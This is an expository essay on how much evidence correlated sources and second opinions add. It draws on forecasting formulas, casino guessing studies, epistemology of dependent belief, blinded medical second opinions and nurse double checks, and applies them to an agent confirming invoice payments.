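When sources estimate a quantity, such as what a job will cost, a single formula can express how much they overlap. Suppose the sources are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. One source's error gives no clue to another's if *r* is 0, and they always make the same error if *r* is 1.

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the variance of each source's error is *v*, the average of *n* independent estimates has an error variance of *v*/*n*. With correlated errors it is larger, at *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, because the part of the error that the sources share doesn't cancel. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of sources, meaning how many fully independent sources would do as well as the *n* correlated ones:

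effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Two answers with a correlation of 0.8 provide as much evidence as 2/1.8, or about 1.11, independent answers. The second answer adds about a ninth of what an independent answer would. At a correlation of 0.5, two answers provide as much evidence as 2/1.5, or about 1.33, independent answers.

| Error correlation | 2 answers | 5 answers | 10 answers | Ceiling |
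|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5 |

The last column is 1/*r*, the formula's limit as *n* grows. At a correlation of 0.8, a thousand answers are worth less than two independent ones. Two answers correlated at 0.2 are worth more than any number correlated at 0.8, so an agent that can ask only one more question usually does better to look for a different kind of source than to ask the same kind again.

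Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper limits on that number as "remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, restate their formula for equally correlated experts and collect measured correlations. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, who forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, had an average correlation of 0.60. By the formula, they were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. Studies of medical judgments found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79, at which any number of experts would be equivalent to at most about 1.3 independent ones.

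Those figures probably exaggerate the problem, because they are correlations between people's judgments, not between their errors. Two good forecasters will agree fairly often because both are right. Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), points out that two people who each answer five out of six yes-or-no questions correctly must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if neither influences the other. An agent should therefore worry if two sources tend to be wrong on the same cases, not just because they usually agree.

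Broomell and Budescu also describe Robin Hogarth's result that adding an adviser who lowers a group's average correlation can be more useful than adding one who is individually more accurate. A supplier's receptionist may know much less about invoices than the company's accountant, but the receptionist's knowledge of the supplier's bank doesn't come from the forged email.

The formula treats all sources as equally accurate and equally correlated. It is for estimates, so it doesn't apply directly to a yes-or-no confirmation. It also leaves out any bias that pushes every source in the same direction by the same amount.

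### Guessing again at the casino

*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) uses promotional competitions run by Holland Casino, a Dutch state-owned chain, to study how much one person's repeated answers are worth. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors received a code that let them guess how many objects were in a large plastic champagne glass. The glass held imitation pearls in the first year, pearls and diamonds in the second, and casino chips in the third. The closest guesses shared €100,000. About 60,000 people a year entered more than once, and the three competitions produced about 1.2 million guesses in total.

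Guessing again helped. In 2013, among people who entered at least twice, the average squared error (on a logarithmic scale, because the guesses varied widely) was 3.12 for the first guess, 2.73 for the second and 2.47 for the average of the two. Averaging different people's guesses helped much more, so the researchers calculated how many people's guesses would be needed to match the accuracy of several guesses from one person. People also improved over the weeks, so the researchers repeated the calculation with each person's guesses in random order to remove the effect of learning.

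| Guesses by one person | Equivalent number of different people | Same, with learning removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.44 to 1.66 | 1.34 to 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.63 to 1.96 | 1.43 to 1.49 |
| Unlimited | 1.59 to 2.06 | 1.46 to 1.57 |

The ranges cover different years and groups of players, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. The last row, for an unlimited number of guesses, is an extrapolation. Even so, ten guesses from one person were worth less than one guess each from two people.

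To explain the result, van Dolder and van den Assem split each error into three parts:

- shared bias, which affects everybody, for example because the shape of the glass misleads people;
- personal bias, which one person brings to every guess, for example by always underestimating depth;
- noise, which changes from one guess to the next.

Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise. Averaging across people also removes the personal biases, since some people guess too high and others too low. Neither removes the shared bias. The variance of the personal bias was about twice that of the noise, so the errors in two guesses by the same person had a correlation of about two-thirds. The ceiling of 1/*r* is then 1.5, in line with the bottom right of the table.

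Shared bias could be large. In 2015 the researchers averaged more than 400,000 guesses using the geometric mean, which suits numbers spread over a wide range, and the result was still 86% too high. In the two earlier years it was 19% and 32% too low. Another hundred thousand visitors would not have corrected those errors. Similarly, if a forged email went to the whole accounts department in the invoice case, the agent could ask six people there and get the same wrong answer from each.

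A second guess was more useful when people waited before making it. When people entered two guesses at the same moment, the correlation between them was above 0.8, and averaging them reduced the squared error by 16 to 18%. When several weeks had passed, the correlation was about 0.5 and the reduction about 30%. People presumably forget some of what led to their first guess, so the second depends less on it. However, the players chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed in other ways, and an earlier replication by other researchers found no benefit from delay. Even with unlimited time between guesses, van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that averaging one person's guesses would be at most as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.75 to 1.99 people.

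Delay would be of limited use to an agent. Few users want to wait three weeks to pay an invoice, and an employee who believed the forged email on Monday may well still believe it at the end of the month. Delay helps correct a false belief mainly if something happens in the meantime, such as the real supplier phoning to ask for the money.

The way someone asks for the second guess also affects its value. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) ran nine studies with 8,465 participants, who estimated things such as the percentage of people in a survey who would rather have a cat than a dog. Some participants had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before making a second. This made them more likely to give a second guess that was more extreme in the same direction. For most questions, this reduced the benefit of averaging and sometimes made the average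 worse than the first guess, and it helped only when the true answer was extreme.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest a reason. Someone who is asked only to guess again may draw a fresh estimate from the same range of possibilities, so an unusually high first guess will probably be followed by a lower one. But someone who has to say which way they were wrong may have no idea, because the first guess was already their best, so they pick a direction and move away from that guess. An agent that asks "Are you sure?" could prompt either kind of thinking. Other researchers, whom Gaertig and Simmons cite, got better second estimates by asking people to assume that the first was wrong and to think of reasons why. An agent could ask, "If this payment turned out to be a mistake, what would the most likely reason be?" We don't know whether that would work, because nobody in these studies was confirming a payment.

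### Estimating a quantity and stating an intent

The number of pearls in a glass doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and if one person always guesses low, other people's guesses help correct that bias. But an employee who wants to pay the April invoice isn't making an estimate that could be biased. If nine colleagues think the employee meant March, all nine are wrong, and averaging the ten answers would only make the result less accurate.

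The casino result therefore gives no reason to prefer other people's answers about what a user wants. Van Dolder and van den Assem say that repeated answers from one person may be useful where only that person is well enough informed, as in "strictly personal matters". Asking a user about their intent again can help remove noise, such as a mistyped month or a hasty click. A different answer after a long delay is harder to interpret. A casino player who changes a guess is still estimating the same number of pearls, but a user who changes an answer may have changed their mind. In that case, the agent should follow the new answer rather than average the two.

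Requests usually combine a wish with a factual belief. A user who says "Pay the supplier's new account" wants the supplier to get the money and believes the account is the supplier's. The user is the authority on the wish, but is only one source among several, and perhaps a poor one, on whether the account number is right. Some statements that sound like intentions are also partly forecasts. A user who says "I'll want this report every week" may be wrong, and a colleague who watched the last three weekly reports go unread might predict better.

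### Does it help if someone agrees with the user?

Philosophers have debated the closely related question of how much more confident an outsider should be in a claim after learning that a second person accepts it because the first person does.

Alvin Goldman argues in *Experts* (2001) that a wholly dependent believer adds no evidence. In his example, a guru's followers accept whatever the guru believes, so a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. The argument uses likelihood ratios, as the payment example does. Learning that the guru believes something multiplies the odds that it is true by some factor. Learning that a follower also believes it multiplies the odds again, by the chance that the follower would agree if the guru were right divided by the chance that the follower would agree if the guru were wrong. A blind follower is certain to agree in both cases, so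 the second factor is 1.

Goldman shows that a follower who agrees with the leader only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds no evidence if the rate is the same whether the leader is right or wrong. Suppose a manager reviews the 976 requests that users confirmed in the invented example and approves 80% of them, but is no better at spotting the wrong ones. The manager approves about 745 right requests and 36 wrong ones, so the share that is wrong is still 4.6%. The manager also blocks 195 payments, which may look like careful scrutiny, but only 4.6% of those are wrong too.

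David Coady (2007) rejects Goldman's principle in *When experts disagree*. He accepts that counting heads is often a bad way to choose between experts but argues that dependent believers can still provide evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his reply with his example of a weather forecast. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may know nothing about the weather but be good at telling which meteorologists to trust. If several sensible people rely on the same one, an outsider has some reason to think that meteorologist reliable, and so more reason to believe the forecast. Coady objects that Goldman's calculation holds the outsider's view of the leader fixed, when learning who follows the leader could change it.

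As Barnett presents it, Jennifer Lackey's 2013 objection distinguishes people who parrot a source from people who rely on it while using their own judgment. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If he looked over her working first, his agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. If he didn't check the answer but had good reason to think Beth was a strong student, his agreement is still evidence that she is reliable. Lackey concludes that one belief can depend entirely on another and still add some evidence.

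Part of this dispute is about what "dependent" means. Goldman accepts that a partly independent believer adds evidence, and gives the example of someone who listens to another person's reasons, looks for objections and finds that the objections fail. This person is similar to Lackey's double-checking student. Goldman and Lackey really disagree about followers who would repeat any answer from the person they have chosen to follow.

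Barnett seems right to ask whether an outsider could have predicted the agreement. If we already know that Chad has judged Beth reliable and will copy whatever she writes, seeing the same answer on his paper adds no evidence. The evidence came from his judgment of Beth, and we would have had it even if he had missed the exam. If we didn't know what he thought of her, his copying adds evidence by revealing it. This test keeps what is persuasive in Coady's weather example without counting every repetition as further evidence.

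A manager may have given an employee authority over payments after years of good work. The agent already has that reason to trust the employee, so the manager's approvals add no evidence if the manager approves each payment because the employee requested it. If the manager instead reads the requests and catches half of the errors that users confirmed, without rejecting any correct requests, the share of approved payments that are wrong in the invented example falls from 4.6% to 2.4%.

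Barnett also shows that two people can be dependent without any contact. Suppose millions of people judge a chicken's sex from the way it walks, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. One person, Dawn, goes by the chicken's head movements, which work equally well. If Dawn says the chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the chicken is about equally likely to be either sex. The millions may never have met, but they were always going to give the same answer, so together they count as one source. Likewise, if two employees in different offices each compare an invoice with the same forged email, their comparisons amount to one check on whether the email is genuine.

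A second source can be somewhat unpredictable and still not be useful. Barnett imagines a student who rolls a die and copies his neighbor's answer unless he rolls a six, when he writes the opposite. Someone who has seen the neighbor's answer can't be certain what the student will write, but reading it tells them only whether he rolled a six.

An earlier proof by Finnur Dellsén seemed to show that agreement between more independent experts is always better evidence. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) shows that this result depends on assuming that more and less independent groups are equally likely to agree on a true claim. If they are instead equally likely to agree on a false one, the result reverses, so independence alone doesn't make a group reliable. Wright values independence because people with different skills and knowledge can raise different objections, but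 adds that discussion sometimes helps, since two experts may be able to rule out an alternative together that neither could rule out alone.

Asking the same source again is sometimes the better choice. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) describe one such case in *The problem of dependency*. When nobody knows whether a measuring device works, getting the same reading twice is evidence that it isn't producing random numbers, and this can be more informative than a reading from a second device. Similarly, when an agent can't tell whether a user is paying attention, a consistent answer to a reworded question could show that the user meant the first answer, though not that the belief behind it was true.

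Pilditch and colleagues distinguish three reasons two sources might agree: they saw the same evidence, they talked to each other, or they have similar training. The correlation can look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. In experiments they cite, people tended to miss the redundancy when sources shared evidence, but judged the effect of a shared background more accurately. This is a reason for an agent to ask a checker what they looked at as well as whether they approve. The answer "I called the number on last year's contract" is good evidence about the new bank account, while "I read the email and it looks fine" mostly repeats evidence the employee already had.

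## Are second medical opinions better when the second doctor does not know the first?

Researchers have measured second answers more directly in medicine than in most fields, because they can send the same biopsy slide or X-ray to many doctors and compare the results. A second opinion is blinded if the second doctor doesn't know what the first one concluded, and primed if they do. If second answers are valuable because they are independent, blinded opinions should be better than primed ones, and the evidence only partly supports this. Blinding makes disagreements more common, and so makes errors easier to notice, but it doesn't clearly make the final diagnosis more accurate.

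### How often second opinions change a diagnosis

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) compared the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after primary care practices referred them to the general internal medicine division of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The final diagnosis matched the original in 12% of cases, refined it in 66% and was distinctly different in 21%.

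Other studies give very different figures. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of second opinions that patients sought themselves. In two of these, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50% and 57% of cases and changed it in 13% and 15%. For cancer, *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) cites an earlier review in which second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 12% to 69% of cases. In *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, another review, the two opinions agreed on the diagnosis for 53% of patients in one study and 96% in another.

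We can infer little from such figures about how often first diagnoses are wrong in general. The Mayo Clinic described its comparison as a way to determine the extent of diagnostic error, but its patients were there because somebody had been unsure what was wrong with them. The comparison left out the far larger number of patients whom nobody thought to refer.

Results also depend on who requests the second opinion. Jahanzeb cites a study of 684 prostate patients in which the second opinion changed the diagnosis in 41% of cases when a urologist had requested it and 25% when the patient had. An agent that consulted a colleague only about odd-looking payments would similarly find a high rate of errors, and its owners would learn little from that rate about ordinary payments.

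The second doctor often has more information, too. A specialist can order tests that a family doctor can't, and symptoms may have developed in the meantime. Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen (2020), in *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, studied 173 patients in Utrecht, where the doctors giving first and second opinions have similar expertise and equipment. Of these patients, 147 arrived with no diagnosis, and the second doctors found one for 21 of them. The other 26 arrived with a diagnosis, which the second doctors confirmed for 15 and replaced for 2. They reached no definite conclusion about the remaining 9. The numbers are small, but in this clinic second opinions rarely replaced an existing diagnosis and more often supplied a missing one.

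The second opinion is not always right, either. The Mayo researchers treated the final diagnosis as correct. None of the 33 studies that Greenfield and colleagues reviewed had a control group or checked whether second opinions had unintended consequences. Jahanzeb describes an American survey of prostate cancer patients in which urologists recommended surgery in 71% of first opinions and 91% of second ones, including for low-risk disease. The second urologists may have corrected an error, introduced one, or seen patients who already leaned toward surgery.

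To learn more, researchers need to use cases with a trustworthy answer and control whether the second doctor sees the first opinion. Two American research projects with overlapping teams did this with skin biopsies.

### How strongly a first diagnosis pulls

Elmore and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, recruited 149 dermatopathologists, doctors who diagnose skin disease under the microscope, to read biopsies of melanocytic lesions. These growths of pigment cells range from harmless moles to invasive melanoma. They are hard to classify, and specialists often disagree about them. Each doctor read one of five sets of 18 slides and placed every case in one of five classes of severity. Together, the sets covered 90 patients.

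At least a year later, the doctors read the same slides again. According to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*, the researchers did not tell them they had seen the slides before. For a random selection of cases, the doctors also saw another specialist's genuine diagnosis, which was always either more severe or less severe than their own earlier one. For the rest, the researchers told them no earlier diagnosis was available. The two rounds produced 5,322 readings.

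Doctors change their minds over a year without prompting, so the cases with no earlier diagnosis served as the comparison. Doctors who saw a more severe diagnosis than their own were 1.52 times as likely to raise theirs as doctors who saw none (95% interval 1.34 to 1.73). Those who saw a less severe one were 1.38 times as likely to lower theirs (1.19 to 1.59).

Seeing another doctor's diagnosis also swayed doctors whose own first reading had been correct. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that seeing a more severe diagnosis made doctors 1.96 times as likely to raise their own if it had been correct, and 1.46 times as likely if it had been wrong. The higher ratio doesn't show that correct doctors raised their diagnosis more often. They may seldom do so unprompted, so even a doubling could involve few cases, and the uncertainty ranges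 overlap. For lowered diagnoses the two ratios were almost equal, at 1.37 and 1.32.

Most of the doctors preferred to see the earlier diagnosis when giving a second opinion, and Healio's *Second opinions often influenced by first diagnosis* (2022) reports that none of them thought it greatly influenced their decisions. About 31% said it didn't influence them at all. According to MDedge, the doctors who reported no influence were 1.29 times as likely to give a more severe diagnosis after seeing one, compared with 1.64 times for those who admitted to some influence. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups shifted toward less severe diagnoses about equally. An agent therefore can't rely on a colleague's promise to ignore what the user said.

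The trial is strong evidence that a first diagnosis influences the second doctor, because what each doctor saw was decided at random. It is weaker evidence that seeing a first opinion makes doctors less accurate overall. The first diagnosis shown always differed from the doctor's own, so a doctor who had been right could only see a wrong one. In practice, the first diagnosis is often correct. Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggests in University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that the effects were large partly because the biopsies were so difficult. She adds that difficult cases most need a second opinion.

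### Three blinded readers against three in sequence

Another study led by Kerr, *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022), used first diagnoses as they came, right or wrong. It took 100 biopsies, 20 from each class of severity, and compared three ways to reach a diagnosis: a single reader, three blinded readers, and three readers in sequence, where the second saw the first diagnosis and the third saw both earlier ones. For each set of three readers, the result was the class that at least two had chosen, or the middle class if all three differed. A result counted as accurate if it matched the consensus of three leading specialists.

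| | Single reader | Three blinded readers | Three readers in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate result | 65.3% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three readers agreed | – | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three agreed, among wrong results | – | 19.0% | 29.9% |
| All three readers differed | – | 9.4% | 4.6% |

Blinding made no clear difference to accuracy. Both groups of three were about four percentage points more accurate than a single reader, and the same was true of the 45 hardest cases, where many doctors had said they would want a second opinion.

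This fits with the Elmore trial because the first diagnosis is sometimes right. If two equally good readers disagree and one of them is correct, it is as likely to be the first as the second. A second reader who leans toward the first will therefore drop a right answer about as often as a wrong one. If the later readers had simply copied the first diagnosis, accuracy would have stayed at about 65%. It rose as much as it did with blinding, so the readers who saw the earlier diagnoses probably used them with some judgment, perhaps by looking again for a feature they had missed.

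Other explanations are possible. The primed readers came from a later study and had slightly more experience. The estimate for blinded readers is also imprecise, ranging from 66.3% to 72.1%, so a real advantage of a point or two for blinding could have gone unnoticed.

The gain from blinding was modest. If three readers each had a 65.3% chance of being right on every slide and their errors were unrelated, at least two of them would be right about 72% of the time. The blinded readers fell short of that, probably because some slides mislead most specialists. Blinding prevents readers from copying each other, but they can still be misled by the same evidence.

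The main harm of priming was that disagreement flagged wrong results less often. When blinded readers reached a wrong result, at least one of them had disagreed 81% of the time, compared with 70% for readers in sequence. In every 1,000 cases, blinded readers would reach about 59 results that were both unanimous and wrong, and readers in sequence about 90. The third reader in a sequence was also more confident after agreeing with the first two, by about half a point on a six-point scale where doctors mostly used only the top three points.

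Agreement is therefore weaker evidence when the readers have seen each other's answers. By the same arithmetic, about 12% of unanimous results were wrong when the readings were blinded, compared with about 15% when they were done in sequence. The Elmore trial might lead one to expect a larger difference. The difference matters most to someone who stops checking once others agree, as an agent might when both the user and a colleague have said yes.

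### What happens after a disagreement

In England's breast screening service, two readers examine each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group arbitrates. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analyzed records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centers, some of which hid the first reader's decision from the second.

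When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 69.8% of the time if they didn't know the first reader's decision and 74.7% of the time if they did. The extra agreements did not go to arbitration, where someone might have spotted a false alarm. With blinding, about 31 in every 1,000 women came back for tests that found no cancer, compared with 33 without it. Both arrangements caught about 82% of cancers.

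The records can't prove that blinding caused the improvement. First readers also recalled fewer women at the times and places where the second reader was blinded, although they had no earlier decision to copy. Cooper and colleagues suggest that those centers may have had more experienced readers or different patients.

In a Dutch screening program that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, blinding the second reader raised the share of cancers caught from 76% to 83%, but it also raised false alarms from 2.2% to 2.6% of women, according to Cooper and colleagues. Blinding produces more disagreements, and the program's rule for settling them determines whether it detects more cancers, raises fewer false alarms or does some of each. An agent needs such a rule before it asks a second person to check a payment. If any objection stops the payment, a blinded colleague will probably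 stop more forged invoices and more genuine ones. If an objection leads to a phone call to the supplier, the company can keep much of the benefit without refusing every payment that looks odd.

The English data also suggest that a routine first answer has little influence on the second reader. When the first reader had not recalled a woman, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time, whether blinded or not. Readers clear about 95% of women, so "no recall" is what a second reader expects. A user's approval of their own request is just as expected, so telling a colleague that the employee wants the payment to go through may do little harm. A specific claim such as "they've moved banks" may influence the colleague more. This is only an inference from X-ray readings, and no study here tested it on requests.

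Influence also depends on who gave the first answer. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) examined 83,265 Scottish cases in which the second reader could look at the first reader's opinion and identity. Second readers were more likely to agree with a first reader who had more experience than they did. The study found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but it covered only 11 readers and left out cancers that appeared between screenings. Deferring to a more experienced colleague may be sensible when the answer depends on skill, but a junior clerk who defers to a director about a new bank account gains nothing from the director's experience if the director has been fooled.

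### Treatment and tact

Doctors can influence each other's treatment choices as well as their diagnoses. For *Do first opinions affect second opinions?* (2012), Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues gave eight imaginary cases to 172 orthopedic surgeons and 160 neurologists in Israel. In each specialty, one group learned what another doctor had recommended and a control group did not. When the other doctor had suggested intervening, surgeons who knew this had 1.44 times the control group's odds of choosing a more interventionist treatment. The effect was clear in four of the eight cases.

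Among the neurologists, the estimated effect was small (1.09) and consistent with no effect. The uncertainty ranges for neurologists and surgeons overlap, so the study does not establish that neurologists are more independent. The participants were also answering a questionnaire, with no patient in front of them. The study does show that doctors in the same experiment can respond differently to a first opinion, so an agent's designers can't assume that a first opinion would influence accountants as much as it influenced dermatopathologists.

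A doctor may also reach an independent view and then not report it. Jahanzeb cites interviews with 26 Dutch cancer specialists, in which doctors giving second opinions described leaving out minor disagreements to protect their relationships with the referring doctors. Elmore says in The Medical Republic's *Should doctors be blinded to first opinions?* that clinicians who know the first diagnosis are more likely to want to support the colleague who made it. Interviews can't show how often this changes what a patient hears, and a minor disagreement may not matter to treatment. But when an agent asks an employee about a manager's request, the employee has a similar and perhaps stronger reason to be tactful.

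Hiding the first answer makes it easier to disagree only if the second person also doesn't know who gave it. A colleague who is asked "Which bank account do we have on file for this supplier?" can answer without contradicting anybody. If the question is "Your manager says the supplier has moved banks. Is that right?", the colleague is being asked to take sides. In a small office, the colleague may guess who is behind the question even if it names nobody.

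### What to tell the second person

Doctors disagree about how much to hide from the second doctor. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, warned in MDedge that the first report may contain critical information, and thought doctors should decide case by case whether to read it. Nima Mesbah Ardakani, a dermatopathologist in Perth, told The Medical Republic that he and his colleagues look at the first opinion only after forming their own. Kerr and colleagues similarly suggest a blinded reading, followed by a discussion if the two doctors disagree.

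An agent could copy that order. It would give the colleague the evidence needed to judge the payment, such as the supplier's name and the invoice, and ask which account the company's records show. It would pass on the employee's explanation only after the colleague had answered, so that it could see what the explanation changed. The colleague should still hear the explanation, because it may include something useful, such as that the employee phoned the supplier on a known number yesterday.

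In the previous section's invented example, a checker who used separate records objected to 40 of 50 wrong requests and 95 of 950 right ones. Suppose the agent passes on each employee's explanation beforehand, and this persuades the checker to drop one objection in four, whether the request is right or wrong. The checker then catches 30 errors instead of 40 and raises about 71 false alarms instead of 95. The share of approved requests that are wrong rises from 1.2% to 2.2%. A company might accept that trade if it loses little from a bad payment, but probably shouldn't if it pays large sums into new accounts.

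Priming is more harmful here than it was for Kerr's readers because one person has better evidence than the other. Two dermatopathologists look at the same slide with similar training, so the first diagnosis is as likely to help as to mislead. In the example, the colleague checking the account has better evidence about it than the employee, so a pull toward the employee's view does more harm than good. But if the employee spent the morning with the supplier and the colleague has only an old contract, the colleague should give the employee's view a lot of weight.

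### Where the comparison with diagnosis fails

Whether a biopsy contains melanoma doesn't depend on what the patient hopes. Kerr and colleagues acknowledge that their specialists' consensus could be wrong for some ambiguous slides, but years of follow-up, or perhaps detailed genetic testing, could in principle reveal the error. So it makes sense to call a reader 65% accurate.

The same is true of a bank account, which belongs either to the supplier or to someone else, but not of what the employee wants. If the employee sincerely and consistently says "April", no later test could show that they really meant the March invoice. The closest equivalent to following the patient is to ask the employee again or see whether they are content with the result, and both depend on the employee.

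Hiding the user's answer from a colleague therefore has no benefit when the question is about intent. Without hearing the employee say "April", the colleague can only guess, and knowing the answer would only let them repeat it.

The patient in these studies is also never one of the readers, so a pathologist who overrules a colleague doesn't overrule the patient. An agent's user both judges the facts, as the pathologist does, and has the wishes to be served, as the patient does. A colleague who says "that account isn't the supplier's" is correcting the user's judgment of the facts, but one who says "you don't really want to pay this supplier" is more like a doctor who tells patients which treatment they prefer.

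Treatment decisions most resemble the decisions an agent usually faces, because they depend on both facts and wishes. A second urologist may know better than the first how likely surgery is to succeed, but only the patient can say how much they would give up to lower the risk of the cancer spreading. This is also why the rise from 71% to 91% in recommendations for surgery is hard to judge without knowing what those patients wanted. Similarly, a colleague can tell the employee that paying today will incur a fee, and the employee can still decide that speed is worth the fee.

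Independent readings could still help an agent tell whether a request is clear. If two people who haven't spoken to each other read "pay the supplier's latest invoice" and pick different invoices, the wording is ambiguous, just as a split among Kerr's readers was a sign of a difficult slide. The agent should then ask the user which invoice they meant.

The agent can also keep the user blind to its interpretation by leaving it out of the question. "Shall I pay the March invoice for 18,000?" shows the employee the agent's choice and so primes the answer, whereas "Which invoice do you want paid, and roughly how much should it be?" makes the employee answer before seeing that choice. If the reply is "April, about 12,000", the agent has found its mistake without asking anyone else. The open question takes longer to answer, so it is most useful when the agent has real doubts about which invoice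 the employee meant or when a wrong payment would be hard to reverse.

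## What happens when a second check becomes routine?

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. The policy often calls for an independent double check, in which each nurse compares the drug with the doctor's order without hearing what the other found. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, such as the drug's name or the dose. A company that makes a second employee approve an agent's payments also relies on a second person's check, which nurses have been doing for decades.

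### Five thousand doses

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Observers recorded each drug and dose and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had received a second check then compared these records with the patients' charts. The reviewer counted wrong drugs and doses as errors, but also departures from hospital policy and manufacturers' instructions, which partly explains the high error rates.

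Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and included a flow chart showing each nurse's part. For the other 1,577, which included creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, nurses could decide whether to double-check.

| | Check required | Check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed double check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
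| Incomplete or no double check | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Adjusted odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

Two nurses took part in over 93% of the required checks, which an auditor could see, but they almost never did the independent check that the policy described. The observers counted a check as primed if even one detail was mentioned aloud, so some of these checks may have been fairly careful. But the nurses knew they were being watched, which probably made them follow the policy more closely than usual.

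The required checks had no clear effect on errors. The odds ratio was 0.89, and a value below 1 means fewer errors with a double check, but the interval runs from a sizable reduction to a modest increase. The comparison also depends on only 231 doses for which nurses skipped or didn't finish a required check. If they did this mainly with simple doses, those doses would have had fewer errors anyway, which would hide some of the benefit of checking. Only 36 checks were independent, far too few to show whether independence would have helped.

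Voluntary checks did better. Nurses who chose to ask for one made fewer errors, mainly fewer wrong doses. Independence can't explain this, since only 7 of the 416 voluntary checks were independent. More likely, it helped that the nurse had a reason to ask. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, perhaps because they were unsure of something. If a nurse asks whether the syringe should hold 3 ml or 0.3 ml, her colleague knows what to look at.

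An observational study can't confirm that explanation, because the nurses decided which doses to check. Careful nurses may both ask for more checks and measure more accurately, in which case their doses would have had fewer errors even without a second nurse. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, but not for how careful or unsure a nurse was. Researchers would have to assign checks to doses at random to learn whether the checks prevented errors.

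Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the search for someone who was free. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 nurse-hours a day.

### A dispute over the evidence

Earlier research was no more conclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three, from a Finnish hospital, linked double checks to fewer errors. Another found no statistically significant difference, and the third recorded only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

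A fair comparison was hardly possible in some of the weaker studies. In a trial of insulin injections, researchers counted errors from nurses' anonymous reports in the double-check group but from patients' records in the other group. People report only some of their errors, so this method would have made double-checking look more effective than it was.

Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organization, objected in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It said that all seven studies that tested for an effect on errors found a reduction. That is too generous, because in one of the seven, at rural hospitals, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient under double checks, compared with 16 of 23 under single checks. Those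 numbers are too small to count against double-checking, but they don't support it either.

ISMP is more persuasive when it argues that hospitals check too much. More than half of the studies covered double checks on all types of medication, whereas ISMP recommends them only for a few tasks where a mistake would be most dangerous. A nurse with two checks in a shift has more time for each than a nurse with thirty. ISMP cites no direct comparison between a few checks and many, though the voluntary checks in Sydney give its argument some support.

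ISMP's guidance from the same year, *Independent Double Checks*, gives an example of a primed check, in which a nurse holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" It also warns that a confusing drug label can mislead both nurses even when they check independently.

Checkers can catch far more errors when they are told exactly what to compare. In a simulation that ISMP cites, nurses did second checks, and researchers planted errors in which the drug was for another patient. The nurses caught 15% of these errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identity.

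### Planted errors

Simulations can measure how many errors nurses miss, because researchers know which errors they planted. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018), 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient. About half of the pairs gave a drug that required a double check, and the rest gave one that didn't. When the vial contained the wrong drug, all of the double-check pairs noticed, compared with 54% of the others. When the dose was wrong, 33% of the double-check pairs noticed, compared with 9% of the others.

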